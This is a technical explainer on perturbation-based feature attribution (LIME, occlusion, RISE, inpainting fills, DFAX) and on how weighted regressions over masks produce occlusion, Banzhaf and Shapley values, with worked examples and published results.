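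The first step assumes that the features are independent, so the kept ones carry no information about the missing ones. Neighbouring patches of a photograph clearly violate this assumption. The second step assumes that the model is linear, so the average output equals the output for the average input. Suppose half of an insurer's drivers are 20 and half are 70, and a model predicts a risk of 0.9 for both groups but 0.1 for a 45-year-old. The average prediction is 0.9, while the prediction for the average age is 0.1. Covert and colleagues accept that the two assumptions rarely both hold, particularly for the complex models that people most want to explain. The assumptions justify replacing removed patches with black only if black is the average.

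Their result depends on interpreting u(S) as a prediction about the label. Someone who wants to know how f responds to its inputs doesn't need that interpretation. Covert and colleagues point out that a prediction consistent with the data can still be wrong.

Conditional sampling is also difficult in practice because the true conditional distribution is unknown. In a dataset with many columns, few or no rows will match the kept values exactly. Researchers have instead fitted Gaussian distributions, trained generative models to fill in the removed values, or hidden features at random during training so that the model learns to treat a blank as missing information. Training a separate model for every subset of features should work best, but it is infeasible for more than a few features. Marginal draws require only a dataset, which helps explain why they are more common.

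### The case for unrealistic inputs

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) says the choice between marginal and conditional draws depends on what the explanation is for. Its example is a linear model, trained on survey data from 25,535 people, that predicts whether a person will die within five years. The model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index gets a score of zero with marginal draws but gets credit with conditional draws, because it correlates with columns the model does use. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists this spreading of credit and the difficulty of estimation as the two main problems with conditional removal.

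Spreading credit this way does not help a rejected loan applicant. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and changed as many as ten, in order, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from marginal draws. This was almost certain to happen, because for a linear model the marginal score is the change in the prediction from setting a feature to its average. Still, the example illustrates that changing a feature the model ignores cannot help the applicant.

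Conditional draws did better in their other experiment. They took real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by their conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by their marginal scores. Crediting a gene the model did not use is helpful here because the biologist cares about the genes, not that particular Lasso. Conditional scores can also reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers left out.

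Researchers disagree about whether marginal or conditional draws should be the default. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal draws for almost all uses, because using conditional draws confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional draws for risk management. They object that marginal draws test the model at points where there is no data, which can give implausibly large scores to strongly correlated features. Chen and colleagues favour marginal draws for most uses, because the goal is usually to explain the model itself.

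An unrealistic input can still be a fair test of what a model computes. If a model's output drops sharply when the background is replaced with grey, the model does respond to grey backgrounds. But this doesn't show that it relies on the scenery in ordinary photographs, because a model can behave differently on unnatural inputs than on real ones. This limits what such explanations prove in an audit.

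### Filling the gap with a generative model

An *inpainter* is a neural network that fills a hole in an image with content that fits the surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen tested how well the inpainter DeepFill removes an object. They cut the bird out of 1,000 bird photographs, filled each hole in four ways and ran a classifier on the results to identify the bird.

| Fill | Still classified correctly |
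|---|---|
| none (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| blur | 26.4% |
| grey | 13.3% |
| inpainting | 8.9% |
| random noise | 4.4% |

Noise removed the bird even more thoroughly than the inpainter did, so the argument for inpainting depends on how realistic its results are. The inpainter worked less well when filling in the background around a bird, because it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. LIME often hides much of the background while leaving the object visible, so some of its samples will have this fault.

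The researchers then replaced the grey fill with the inpainter in occlusion, which slides a grey square of 29 by 29 pixels across the image, and in LIME with 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples. They left everything else the same and used 2,000 photographs each from ImageNet (objects) and Places365 (scenes).

Inpainting made occlusion less sensitive to the square's position. With a larger square placed entirely outside the object, the probability changed by an average of 0.09 with grey and 0.04 with inpainting. The gains in accuracy were smaller. On ImageNet, inpainting reduced the error in locating the object from 41.9% to 39.0% for occlusion and from 28.1% to 26.6% for LIME. Both methods also improved on a deletion test, which blanks out the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the probability falls. LIME's score fell from 0.136 to 0.117, where lower is better and a random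 map scores 0.208. On a third measure, LIME did no better with inpainting than with grey.

LILI, a method by Lindl and colleagues, applies the same idea with a newer inpainter, LaMa. To measure realism, they made five altered versions of each of 10,000 photographs and computed the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features a network extracts from altered and real images. Lower values mean the two sets are more alike. LaMa scored 6.7. DeepFill, the inpainter used in the 2019 experiments, scored 56.5, which was worse than the 30.5 for LIME's flat patches of average colour.

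A low distance does not show that anything was removed, however, because an inpainter that put the missing object back perfectly would score very well. LaMa sometimes put objects back. In one photograph, the superpixel covering three rose hips left traces of them at its edge, and LaMa repainted the rose hips from those traces. LILI therefore lets the user widen each hole by a few pixels. With eight extra pixels, the rose hips disappeared and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply.

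Of the three methods, only LILI ranked the sticking plaster first. Over 100 photographs it also did best on the saliency metric, which crops the image to the highlighted area and gives a better score when the crop is small and the classifier still recognises it. LILI with holes widened by three pixels averaged −1.82 and LIME averaged −1.63, where lower is better. At equal confidence, that difference corresponds to a crop about 17% smaller, a modest gain compared with the variation between photographs. Each LILI explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4.

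The two papers differ on whether inpainting makes LIME more stable. Agarwal and Nguyen ran each method five times with 500 samples per run, and found that inpainting made LIME's maps more alike from run to run. It helped most with scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, while grey fill was more stable for birds and medium-sized objects. Lindl and colleagues ran each method ten times and scored how consistent the rankings of the top ten superpixels were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain LIME scored 0.89, LILI 0.85 and LIME with DeepFill 0.72.

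The different baselines may account for this. A grey fill often pushes the probability close to zero regardless of which superpixels are hidden, so the regression has little variation to fit. Lindl and colleagues compared inpainting with LIME's milder average-colour fill, and LIME's default settings also use twice as many samples. They suggest that inpainting could reduce stability because an inpainter fills the same superpixel differently depending on which others are missing, whereas the average colour stays the same.

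### Attribution without altered inputs

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, propose to avoid the replacement problem altogether. They define feature attribution so that an explanation is valid only if it comes from an unmodified dataset, a condition that LIME and the usual sampled versions of Shapley values do not meet. Their own method, DFAX, takes a dataset and the model's predictions for it, and scores feature s of an input x as

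score(s) = p(xₛ | predicted class) − p(xₛ | all other classes)

Here p estimates how common values close to xₛ are among the examples the model assigns to each group. A word gets a high score if it is common in reviews the model classifies as positive and rare in the others. DFAX is very fast because it does not need to query the model again.

Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten datasets of tables, text and images against five other methods, not including standard LIME. The best competitor was DLIME, a variant that fits its linear model to real examples near the input. On the deletion test, where lower is better, DFAX averaged 0.32, against 0.46 for DLIME and 0.57 for random scores. This test replaces features with random numbers, which creates the kind of synthetic input that the definition rules out. Li and Ting defend this on the grounds that they do it only for evaluation. In another test,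 they kept the 157 highest-scoring of 314 genes for each tissue sample and scrambled the rest. The classifier's prediction stayed the same for 95.6% of the samples with DFAX and 79.5% with DLIME.

These are strong results, but DFAX scores each feature separately. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is "yes", and each is "yes" half the time. Each feature is then "yes" half the time in both classes, so DFAX gives both a score of zero even though together they determine the output. DFAX would also give credit to body mass index in the mortality example, for the same reason that conditional draws do.

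Li and Ting acknowledge that LIME, unlike DFAX, addresses how a model behaves across its whole input space, but they see few practical uses for knowing this. One use is telling apart two models that make the same predictions on every example in the dataset for different reasons, since DFAX would give both the same explanation.

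## Removing one part at a time and removing many at once

Once the components and replacement values are fixed, a perturbation method still has to choose which masks to try. The cheapest choice is to remove each component once while leaving all the others in place. This method, *occlusion*, gives component i the score

score(i) = u(D) − u(D without i)

If a classifier gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of "dog" and covering the ears lowers it to 0.6, the ears score 0.3. A negative score means that removing a part raises the output.

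### Sliding a square across an image

Zeiler and Fergus moved their grey square across the image instead of dividing it into superpixels. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), the square moves from left to right and top to bottom in steps of a fixed width, called the *stride*, and the changes in output form a heat map.

Agarwal and Nguyen moved their 29-pixel square across images of 224 by 224 pixels with a stride of 3, which gave 66 by 66 positions, or 4,356 altered images. They recorded each drop in probability at the square's centre and stretched the resulting grid to the size of the image. A stride of 1 would have required 38,416 images, which was too slow. With a stride of 3, neighbouring squares share 90% of their area, so the map looks more detailed than it is.

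The same procedure works for values inside a network. For each position of the square, Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the activity of the *feature map* that responded most strongly to the uncovered image. A feature map is a group of internal units that detect the same pattern in different places. In a photograph of a car, this map responded to the text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong internal response to part of an image therefore does not mean that the prediction depends on that part.

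### Averaging over replacement values

*Prediction difference analysis* replaces the grey square with an average over many possible contents. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, developed it for images from a method that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published in 2008. The output without feature i is

u(D without i) = Σ p(v | the other features) · f(x with v in place of xᵢ)

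where the sum runs over the possible values v. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko simplified this by using marginal draws, which ignore the other features. For images, Zintgraf and colleagues considered that too crude, because a pixel depends heavily on its neighbours. They removed patches of 10 by 10 pixels and drew replacements from a bell-curve model, conditioned on the surrounding pixels in a patch of 14 by 14. Each pixel's score was the average over all the patches that contained it.

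In their examples, the conditional maps concentrated more on the object than maps made with patches copied from other images. Conditional draws also lower the score of anything that the rest of the input predicts well, even if the model relies on it. In the earlier example of a model that outputs a person's income and ignores the rent, removing income lowers the output by 1 with marginal draws but by only 0.2 with conditional draws, because the rent still predicts most of the income.

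Zintgraf and colleagues measured the change in log odds instead of the change in probability:

score(i) = log₂ odds(with i) − log₂ odds(without i), where odds = p / (1 − p)

On this scale, a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 scores about 3.5 and a fall from 0.59 to 0.50 scores about 0.5, although both are falls of 0.09. The scale is useful when a classifier is so confident that its probabilities barely change.

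The map also depends on which output the method tracks. A class can lose probability because the evidence for it has been removed or because another class's score has risen. Zintgraf and colleagues used a photograph of an elephant for which the network's top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps for the three classes looked alike when they tracked the raw class scores, but when they tracked the final probabilities, the ears stood out as the feature that separated one kind from the others.

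Patch size also affects the map. Removing a single pixel had a measurable effect, which surprised the researchers, but the signs of the scores were hard to interpret at that scale. Very large patches made the maps blurry.

The equivalent of occlusion for text is *leave-one-out* deletion, which removes each word in turn and records how much the output changes. Suppose a classifier gives the review "The plot is dull and the acting is dreadful" a 0.95 probability of being negative. Deleting only "dull" lowers this to 0.93 and deleting only "dreadful" lowers it to 0.92, so the two words score 0.02 and 0.03. Deleting both might lower it to 0.40, a drop of 0.55 that can't be inferred from the two scores.

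### Redundant evidence and joint evidence

The two words in the review are *redundant*, meaning that either is enough for the classifier, so removing one changes little. For the same reason, occlusion gives all four segments of the zebra image a score of zero, so it cannot distinguish the zebra from the grass. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, showed that this happens with real networks. They took a photograph of two zebras, made three altered versions, one without a zebra's head and two without part of a body, and ran five image classifiers on each version. The largest fall in the probability of "zebra" was less than 0.01, and in four of the fifteen cases the probability rose slightly.

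When the important parts all score close to zero, small accidental effects can decide the ranking. In a photograph of a tiger, prediction difference analysis also marked the grass as relevant. Gu and Tresp suggest that removing part of the tiger had little effect because the rest was still visible, so even a small drop from removing some grass stood out. Tracking the raw class scores instead of the probabilities did not always fix this.

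Occlusion makes the opposite error when the evidence is joint. Suppose a model outputs 0.9 for a loan application that includes both proof of income and proof of address, and 0.1 otherwise. Removing either document lowers the output by 0.8, so occlusion gives each document a score of 0.8. The two scores add up to 1.6, although removing both documents lowers the output by only 0.8. With five required documents, the scores would add up to 4.0. Each score correctly measures the effect of one removal, but the scores do not divide the output among the documents.

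Gu and Tresp tried to fix the redundancy problem by keeping one component at a time instead of removing one. For each component, they subtract the output it produces alone from the original output and divide the difference equally among the other components. A component's score is the sum of its shares. In their example, a classifier outputs the largest of three numbers, and the input is (1, 1, 0). Occlusion gives all three numbers a score of zero, while the new method gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. This works because the first two numbers can each produce the full output alone.

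With joint evidence, however, no component can produce the output alone. If a model needs both of the first two components and ignores a third, each component alone produces an output of zero, so the new method gives all three the same score.

Another possible remedy is to remove larger groups. Fifty superpixels form 1,225 pairs, which is manageable, but they form 19,600 groups of three, and redundant evidence may be spread over more than three superpixels. Štrumbelj and Kononenko sampled random groups of many sizes, which avoids having to guess the right size in advance.

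### A test with known answers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME could identify the features that a model used. They trained two kinds of classifier on book and DVD reviews, with 2,000 reviews in each collection. One was a sparse *logistic regression*, which adds up a weight for each word and converts the total into a probability. The other was a decision tree. They limited both to at most ten features for any review, so they knew which features each classifier used. They then measured *recall*, the share of those features that each explanation method found.

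LIME, with 15,000 samples per explanation, found more than 90% of the features for both classifiers on both collections. The researchers compared it with the greedy word-removal method from their crowd-worker experiment, which here could list at most ten words. The greedy method did substantially worse on decision trees than on logistic regression, because changing one feature often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged. Suppose a tree labels a review positive if it contains "excellent", and otherwise checks for "loved". In a review with both words, deleting either one makes no difference, so the greedy method ranks neither word above an irrelevant one.

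The result supports removing many words at once, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to the greedy method, which stops when the prediction changes. If two deletions are enough, it lists two words and cannot find the other eight, however well it ranks them. Recall also measures only whether the right words appear in the list, not whether their scores are the right size.

A second experiment depended more on the sizes of the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and called a prediction untrustworthy if removing all of those features together changed it. A linear surrogate can estimate the effect of removing the group by subtracting the features' coefficients. The greedy method provides only a list of words, so the simulated user distrusted any prediction whose list contained a marked word. LIME identified the trustworthy predictions best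 for all the models tested. Part of its advantage comes from providing scores that a user can add up.

### RISE: averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed a method that also hides many parts at once but does not fit a regression. RISE scores a location by the average output over the random masks that leave it visible:

score(i) = average of u(S) over the sampled sets S that contain i

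To make a mask, RISE starts with a 7 by 7 grid and sets each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability. It enlarges the grid to slightly larger than the image, smoothing the edges between cells, and crops it to the image's size at a random offset. It multiplies the image by this mask, which leaves some regions visible, removes others and dims the borders between them. Switching individual pixels on and off would create far too many possible masks, and Petsiuk and colleagues feared that such fine changes could cause erratic outputs.

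RISE runs the classifier on every masked image, multiplies each mask by the output it produced, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the number of masks times the average mask value. In one example, a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep, possibly because the training data contained few black sheep.

Like RISE, LIME's image version hides each region with probability 1/2 and records the output. But LIME's regions are superpixels with fixed boundaries, whereas RISE shifts its grid from mask to mask, so RISE can give every pixel its own score. LIME also gives more weight to images with fewer missing parts, while RISE weights all its masks equally. LIME fits all the coefficients together, but RISE averages the outputs for each location separately.

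Two small models show how these summaries differ. Each has three components, A, B and C, and ignores C. The first outputs 1 if A or B is present, and the second outputs 1 only if both are. Removed components count as absent. The table gives the scores for A, B and C. Its last two rows use all eight masks with equal weight.

| Summary | A or B is enough | A and B are both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
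| Output with one component alone | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Average output when visible (as in RISE) | 1, 1, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 |
| Linear regression | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

RISE ranks A and B above C in both models, but C's score is not zero because the model often outputs 1 while C is visible, and RISE does not subtract the average output when C is hidden. With independent masks that hide each component half the time, a component's RISE score equals the average output over all masks plus half the difference between the average outputs with the component visible and hidden. The ranking is therefore the same as for that difference, but a RISE map does not directly show which regions lower the output.

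The regression gives C zero, but it also gives the same scores for two models that work differently. Only the intercept differs, at 0.25 for the first model and −0.25 for the second, and a picture with highlighted superpixels does not show it. Occlusion gives the two models different scores. A user who has already run LIME can add occlusion with little extra computation, and a component that scores high in an equally weighted regression but near zero under occlusion probably has a substitute elsewhere in the input. LIME's proximity weights make this comparison less clear, because they give more weight to images with few missing parts and so bring LIME's scores closer to those of occlusion.

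Random sampling also affects RISE and LIME differently. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.9 for every masked image. LIME's regression gives every component a score of zero, whichever masks it draws. RISE divides by the expected number of masks in which a location is visible, not the actual number, so with 4,000 on-off masks its scores would typically differ from 0.9 by about 0.014 by chance. Petsiuk and colleagues report that some of their maps were noisy, especially when objects varied in size.

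In their tests on ImageNet photographs, RISE did better than LIME and a sliding square. They used the deletion test and an *insertion test*, which starts from a blurred image, restores the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the probability rises. For the network ResNet-50, the deletion scores were 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME and 0.142 for the sliding square, where lower is better. The insertion scores, in the same order, were 0.727, 0.694 and 0.662, where higher is better. However, RISE used 8,000 masks for this network and LIME used only 1,000 samples, so the experiment does not show which method would do better with the same number of queries.

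### What each method costs

With d components, occlusion needs d + 1 queries, one for each removal and one for the original input. For LIME and RISE, the number of queries depends on how many masks the user samples. The table compares the number of queries needed for one explanation, assuming 224 by 224 pixel images for the methods that use a sliding square.

| Method | Queries |
|---|---|
| Occlusion of 50 superpixels | 51 |
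| Occlusion, square of 64 pixels, stride 8 | 442 |
| LIME, image default | 1,000 |
| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000 |
| Occlusion, square of 29 pixels, stride 3 | 4,357 |
| Prediction difference analysis, patch of 10 pixels, 10 draws | about 462,000 |

So occlusion takes little computation only when there are few components. Sliding a small square with a short stride takes more computation than LIME. Prediction difference analysis also repeats the calculation for several draws at each position, and took Zintgraf and colleagues between 20 and 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

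Some newer methods use their queries to search for a good set of regions instead of sampling at random. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a greedy search that repeatedly adds the region that raises the output most. With 64 regions, this takes about 4,000 queries. The search can still miss joint evidence, because a region that helps only in combination with another looks useless when tested by itself.

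Their own method, TRACE, starts with random sets of regions of a fixed size, keeps the sets with the highest outputs and makes the regions in them more likely to be chosen in the next round. For photographs that a CLIP image model classified correctly, starting the greedy search from TRACE's best set raised the insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868 and used slightly fewer queries. A TRACE set can also serve as the explanation by itself, but unlike LIME, it only identifies a group of regions that produces a high output and doesn't show how much each region contributes.

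### When one removal is the right question

Occlusion directly answers some questions people ask about a model's output. For example, a loan applicant may ask whether the model would still have rejected the application without one missed payment on record. If the output stays the same when only that payment is removed, the answer is yes, even if the payment would have mattered in an application with fewer other problems. An average over thousands of versions of the application with random parts missing would not answer the question.

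Covert and colleagues connect this kind of reasoning with *subtractive counterfactuals*, a term from psychology for imagining that an event didn't happen in order to judge its influence on an outcome. They also cite a user study in which people found charts of Shapley values harder to understand than simpler explanations. An occlusion score is easy to state in a sentence, such as "Without this word, the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.92." The method involves no random sampling, so the score is the same every time if the model is deterministic and the replacement value is fixed.

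The result of a removal test applies only to the removal that was tested. Suppose a clinic finds that leaving out either of two blood tests alone does not change a patient's predicted risk. The clinic can leave out one of the tests for that patient, but before leaving out both, it needs to query the model with both results removed.

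## One regression that yields occlusion, Banzhaf and Shapley values

For the image with a zebra in three of its four segments, occlusion gives every segment a score of zero, while LIME gives each zebra segment about 0.05. Both sets of scores come from least-squares fits of a linear model to the same 16 outputs, and they differ only in how they weight the 16 masks. Other weights produce the Banzhaf and Shapley values, which game theorists devised decades before they were used to explain classifiers.

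### Three choices

Covert and colleagues describe a method by how it removes features, which output it tracks and how it summarizes the results. The table shows these three choices for seven of their 26 methods. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods based on Shapley values. A permutation test shuffles one column of a dataset and measures how much worse the model's predictions become.

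| Method | Removal | Output tracked | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | fixed value | prediction | remove one component |
| Prediction difference analysis | conditional draws | prediction | remove one component |
| RISE | fixed value | prediction | average output when visible |
| LIME, images | default values | prediction | linear fit |
| LIME, tables | draws from other ranges | prediction | linear fit |
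| SHAP | marginal or conditional draws | prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | marginal draws | loss over a dataset | remove one component |

The sign of a feature's score can depend on which output the method tracks. Suppose a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf because of the snow around it. If the method tracks the probability of "wolf", snow gets a positive score because it raises that probability. If the method tracks the negative of the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the prediction is, snow gets a negative score because it increases the loss.

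LIME is the only one of the 26 methods that summarises by fitting a linear model. Covert and colleagues point out that image LIME shares its other two choices with occlusion and RISE. If all three use the same components and the same fill, any difference between their scores comes from the summary alone. Users can also mix the choices, for example by applying LIME's linear fit to outputs averaged over conditional draws. Covert and colleagues tested more than 60 new combinations.

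### LIME with unlimited samples

LIME draws its masks at random, so its scores depend partly on chance. As the sample grows, the share of samples that use a given set S approaches the probability p(S) of drawing it. LIME's weighted sum of squared errors, divided by the number of samples, then approaches

Σ over all sets S of p(S) · π(S) · [b₀ + Σ bᵢ (for i in S) − u(S)]²

where π(S) is the proximity weight, b₀ is the intercept and the other coefficients are the scores. If the replacement values are random, individual outputs vary around their average u(S). This adds a constant to the sum and does not move its minimum.

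LIME draws a set S with probability p(S) and weights it by the proximity kernel π(S). The product w(S) = p(S) · π(S) is the *effective weighting*, the total influence of the set on the fit. If LIME draws a set half as often but weights it twice as heavily, its influence stays the same. The proximity kernel alone therefore does not determine how local a LIME explanation is. Covert and colleagues combine the two factors into one weighting function and add LIME's penalty on the coefficients. Without the penalty, the problem is ordinary weighted least squares, and only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because doubling every weight leaves the best fit unchanged.

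Each score is then a weighted sum of the outputs u(S), with multipliers that depend only on the masks and their weights. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that occlusion, RISE, Shapley and Banzhaf scores are also weighted sums of these outputs.

The weights make no difference if the components do not interact. Suppose u(S) is 0.1 when no components are present, the first component adds 0.5 and the second adds 0.3. A linear model then fits the output for every mask exactly, so any weighting that determines the coefficients gives scores of 0.5 and 0.3. Garreau and Mardaoui prove a version of this for linear image models, showing that LIME's coefficients do not depend on the bandwidth. The weights matter when components are redundant or work only in combination, because no linear model can then match all the outputs.

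### Weight at one end only

Suppose only the unchanged input and the d inputs with one component missing have any weight. A perfect fit has to satisfy

b₀ + b₁ + … + b_d = u(D)

b₀ + b₁ + … + b_d − bᵢ = u(D without i), for each component i

These are d + 1 equations in d + 1 unknowns, so a linear model can satisfy all of them. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives bᵢ = u(D) − u(D without i), which is occlusion. The relative weights of these d + 1 inputs don't matter, because the error is zero for all of them.

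The intercept is u(D) minus the sum of the scores, and it can be far from u(∅). In the loan example with two required documents, the occlusion scores add up to 1.6, so the intercept is 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.7. The linear model therefore predicts −0.7 for an application with neither document, where the real output is 0.1. It is exact for the complete application and for single removals, but it extrapolates badly to larger removals.

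If all the weight is on the empty set and the d sets with a single component, the same argument gives b₀ = u(∅) and bᵢ = u({i}) − u(∅), the rise in output when component i appears alone. Covert and colleagues call this summary "include individual". In the zebra image, it gives each zebra segment 0.8, and the linear model then predicts 2.5 for the original image, which is too large to be a probability.

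### Equal weight on every mask

If every mask has the same weight, each component is present in half of them, independently of the others. When the inputs to a regression are uncorrelated, each coefficient is the input's covariance with the output divided by the input's variance. For zᵢ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability:

- the variance is 1/4
- the covariance is 1/4 × (average output with i present − average output with i absent)

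Dividing gives

bᵢ = average output with i present − average output with i absent

Each mask that contains i has a partner that differs only in lacking i. Pairing them turns the difference between the two averages into an average of marginal contributions:

bᵢ = (1 / 2ᵈ⁻¹) · Σ over sets S without i of [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)]

This is the *Banzhaf value*, which generalises a measure of each voter's influence in a voting system. Covert and colleagues credit Hammer and Holzman (1992) with the link to least squares. In the zebra image, adding segment 1 raises the output by 0.8 only if segments 2 and 3 are both missing. This holds for two of the eight sets of other segments, so the Banzhaf value of segment 1 is 0.8 × 2/8 = 0.2.

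The derivation also works when each component is present independently with a probability q other than one half. The coefficient is then a *weighted Banzhaf value*, the component's average marginal contribution when each other component is present with probability q. Each zebra segment gets 0.8 × (1 − q)². As q approaches 1, the scores approach those of occlusion, and as q approaches 0, they approach the effect of adding each component alone.

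LIME for tables computes weighted Banzhaf values, apart from sampling noise and the effect of its small penalty, because the columns remain independent in its weighted sample. With ten numerical columns and default settings, q is about 0.27. If a model followed the zebra rule, giving the high output whenever at least one of three columns was in its original range, each of the three would score 0.43. This is more than twice the Banzhaf value, while occlusion would give each column zero.

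### The Shapley kernel

The *Shapley value* is component i's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the components could be added. Equivalently, we can average its marginal contribution over all sets of the same size, then average over the sizes from 0 to d − 1:

φᵢ = (1/d) · Σ over sets S without i of [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and |S| is the number of components in S. A zebra segment contributes, on average, 0.8 to the empty set, 0.267 to sets of one other segment, and 0 to sets of two or three. The mean of these four averages is 0.267.

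To find the weights that make a regression produce these scores, consider any effective weighting that depends only on how many components a set contains. At the best fit, the derivative of the weighted error with respect to each coefficient is zero. If we subtract the condition for component j from the one for component i, every set that contains both or neither drops out. The result is

bᵢ − bⱼ = weighted average of [u(T ∪ {i}) − u(T ∪ {j})]

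over all sets T that contain neither i nor j, where the weight of T is the effective weight of a set with one more component than T. The difference between two scores therefore depends only on comparisons in which one of the two components is present and the other is absent.

Subtracting one Shapley formula from another gives the same kind of average, with every size of T counting equally. There are C(d − 2, t) sets T of size t, so each one needs a weight proportional to 1/C(d − 2, t). Up to a constant factor, that is the *Shapley kernel*:

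π(S) = (d − 1) / (C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|))

With these weights, the differences between the regression's coefficients match the differences between the Shapley values. The kernel is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the linear model has to be exact for both:

- b₀ = u(∅)
- b₁ + … + b_d = u(D) − u(∅)

The Shapley values have the same sum. Two lists of numbers with the same differences and the same sum are identical, so the coefficients are the Shapley values. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) proves this another way. The coefficients and the Shapley values are both linear in u, so it is enough to check that they agree on set functions that are 1 for a single set and 0 for all others.

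Lundberg and Lee's *KernelSHAP* fits this regression to a sample of masks. Covert and colleagues trace the result to Charnes and colleagues in 1988. The kernel concentrates its weight on few masks, which makes sampling difficult in practice. With 50 components, 23% of its finite weight falls on the 100 masks that keep or remove exactly one component, and flipping a coin for each component would almost never produce any of them. A program can instead draw masks in proportion to the kernel, but it must then weight them equally in the fit. Applying the kernel again as a weight would square it, and the coefficients would not in general be Shapley values.

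The Shapley value is also the average of the weighted Banzhaf values over q from 0 to 1. If each of the other components is present with probability q, the chance of a particular set of size s is qˢ(1 − q)ᵈ⁻¹⁻ˢ. The average of this over q is s!(d − 1 − s)!/d!, which is the weight of that set in the Shapley formula. For a zebra segment, the average of 0.8 × (1 − q)² is 0.8/3, or 0.267.

### Where LIME's own weight falls

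Image LIME draws every mask with the same probability, so its effective weighting is proportional to its proximity kernel. As the bandwidth grows, all the weights approach 1. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the score of superpixel j then approaches

2 · (E[f | zⱼ = 1] − E[f])

E[f] is the average output over all masks, and E[f | zⱼ = 1] is the average over masks that keep superpixel j. Since half the masks keep j, E[f] is midway between the averages with and without j. So 2(E[f | zⱼ = 1] − E[f]) is the difference between those two averages, which is the Banzhaf value.

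At the other extreme, as the bandwidth shrinks to zero, the exact fit approaches occlusion. The weight of masks with two or more components missing becomes negligible compared with the weight of masks with one missing. Any error on the single removals or the original then costs more than it could save elsewhere, and d + 1 coefficients are enough to eliminate those errors. For the zebra image, the exact score of each zebra segment is 0.175 at a bandwidth of 1, 0.049 at the default of 0.25 and 0.00001 at 0.1. (This limit needs all the single removals to be in the sample, which is unlikely when there are many superpixels.)

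The default bandwidth has much less effect when there are more superpixels. In an image with 100 superpixels, nearly all masks remove about half of them, and weighting the masks by the kernel lowers the average number removed only from 50 to about 49. If three of the 100 superpixels showed the zebra and the classifier used the same rule, the exact fit at the default bandwidth would give each of them about 0.19. So for photographs with many superpixels, image LIME's scores are close to Banzhaf values.

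Garreau and Mardaoui's *shape detector* illustrates this for evidence that counts only in combination. The detector outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies in one superpixel and removed superpixels are blacked out, that superpixel scores 1 and the rest score 0. If the shape is split over p superpixels, each one affects the output only when the other p − 1 are visible. At a large bandwidth that happens in one mask out of 2ᵖ⁻¹, so each superpixel scores about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. In tests on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 samples per run, LIME's scores agreed well with the theory.

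Garreau and Mardaoui describe this as dividing the importance evenly among the superpixels, which is accurate for two, but with five, each gets 0.0625 and the total is only 0.31. They also note that the score halves even if only a tiny part of the shape falls in the second superpixel. A slightly different segmentation can therefore halve a score.

Text LIME has a different effective weighting. Every number of deletions is equally likely, so each deletion count has the same total weight before the proximity kernel applies. The total weight of the Shapley kernel for s deletions is (d − 1)/(s(d − s)), which is largest when almost nothing or almost everything is missing. Those masks need extra weight because few of them keep one of two given words and delete the other. In a text with 100 distinct words, the chance that a mask does this is only 2% with one word missing, but about 51% with 50 missing.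 The Shapley kernel compensates for this difference exactly, while equal weight per count lets the masks with about half the words missing dominate.

Mardaoui and Garreau derive approximate LIME scores for long texts when the model outputs 1 only if p particular words are all present. At a very large bandwidth, each of the p words scores about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)) and the other words score close to zero. The table compares this with the other summaries.

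| Parts needed | Occlusion | Shapley value | Text LIME, large bandwidth | Banzhaf value; image LIME, large bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.143 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.002 |

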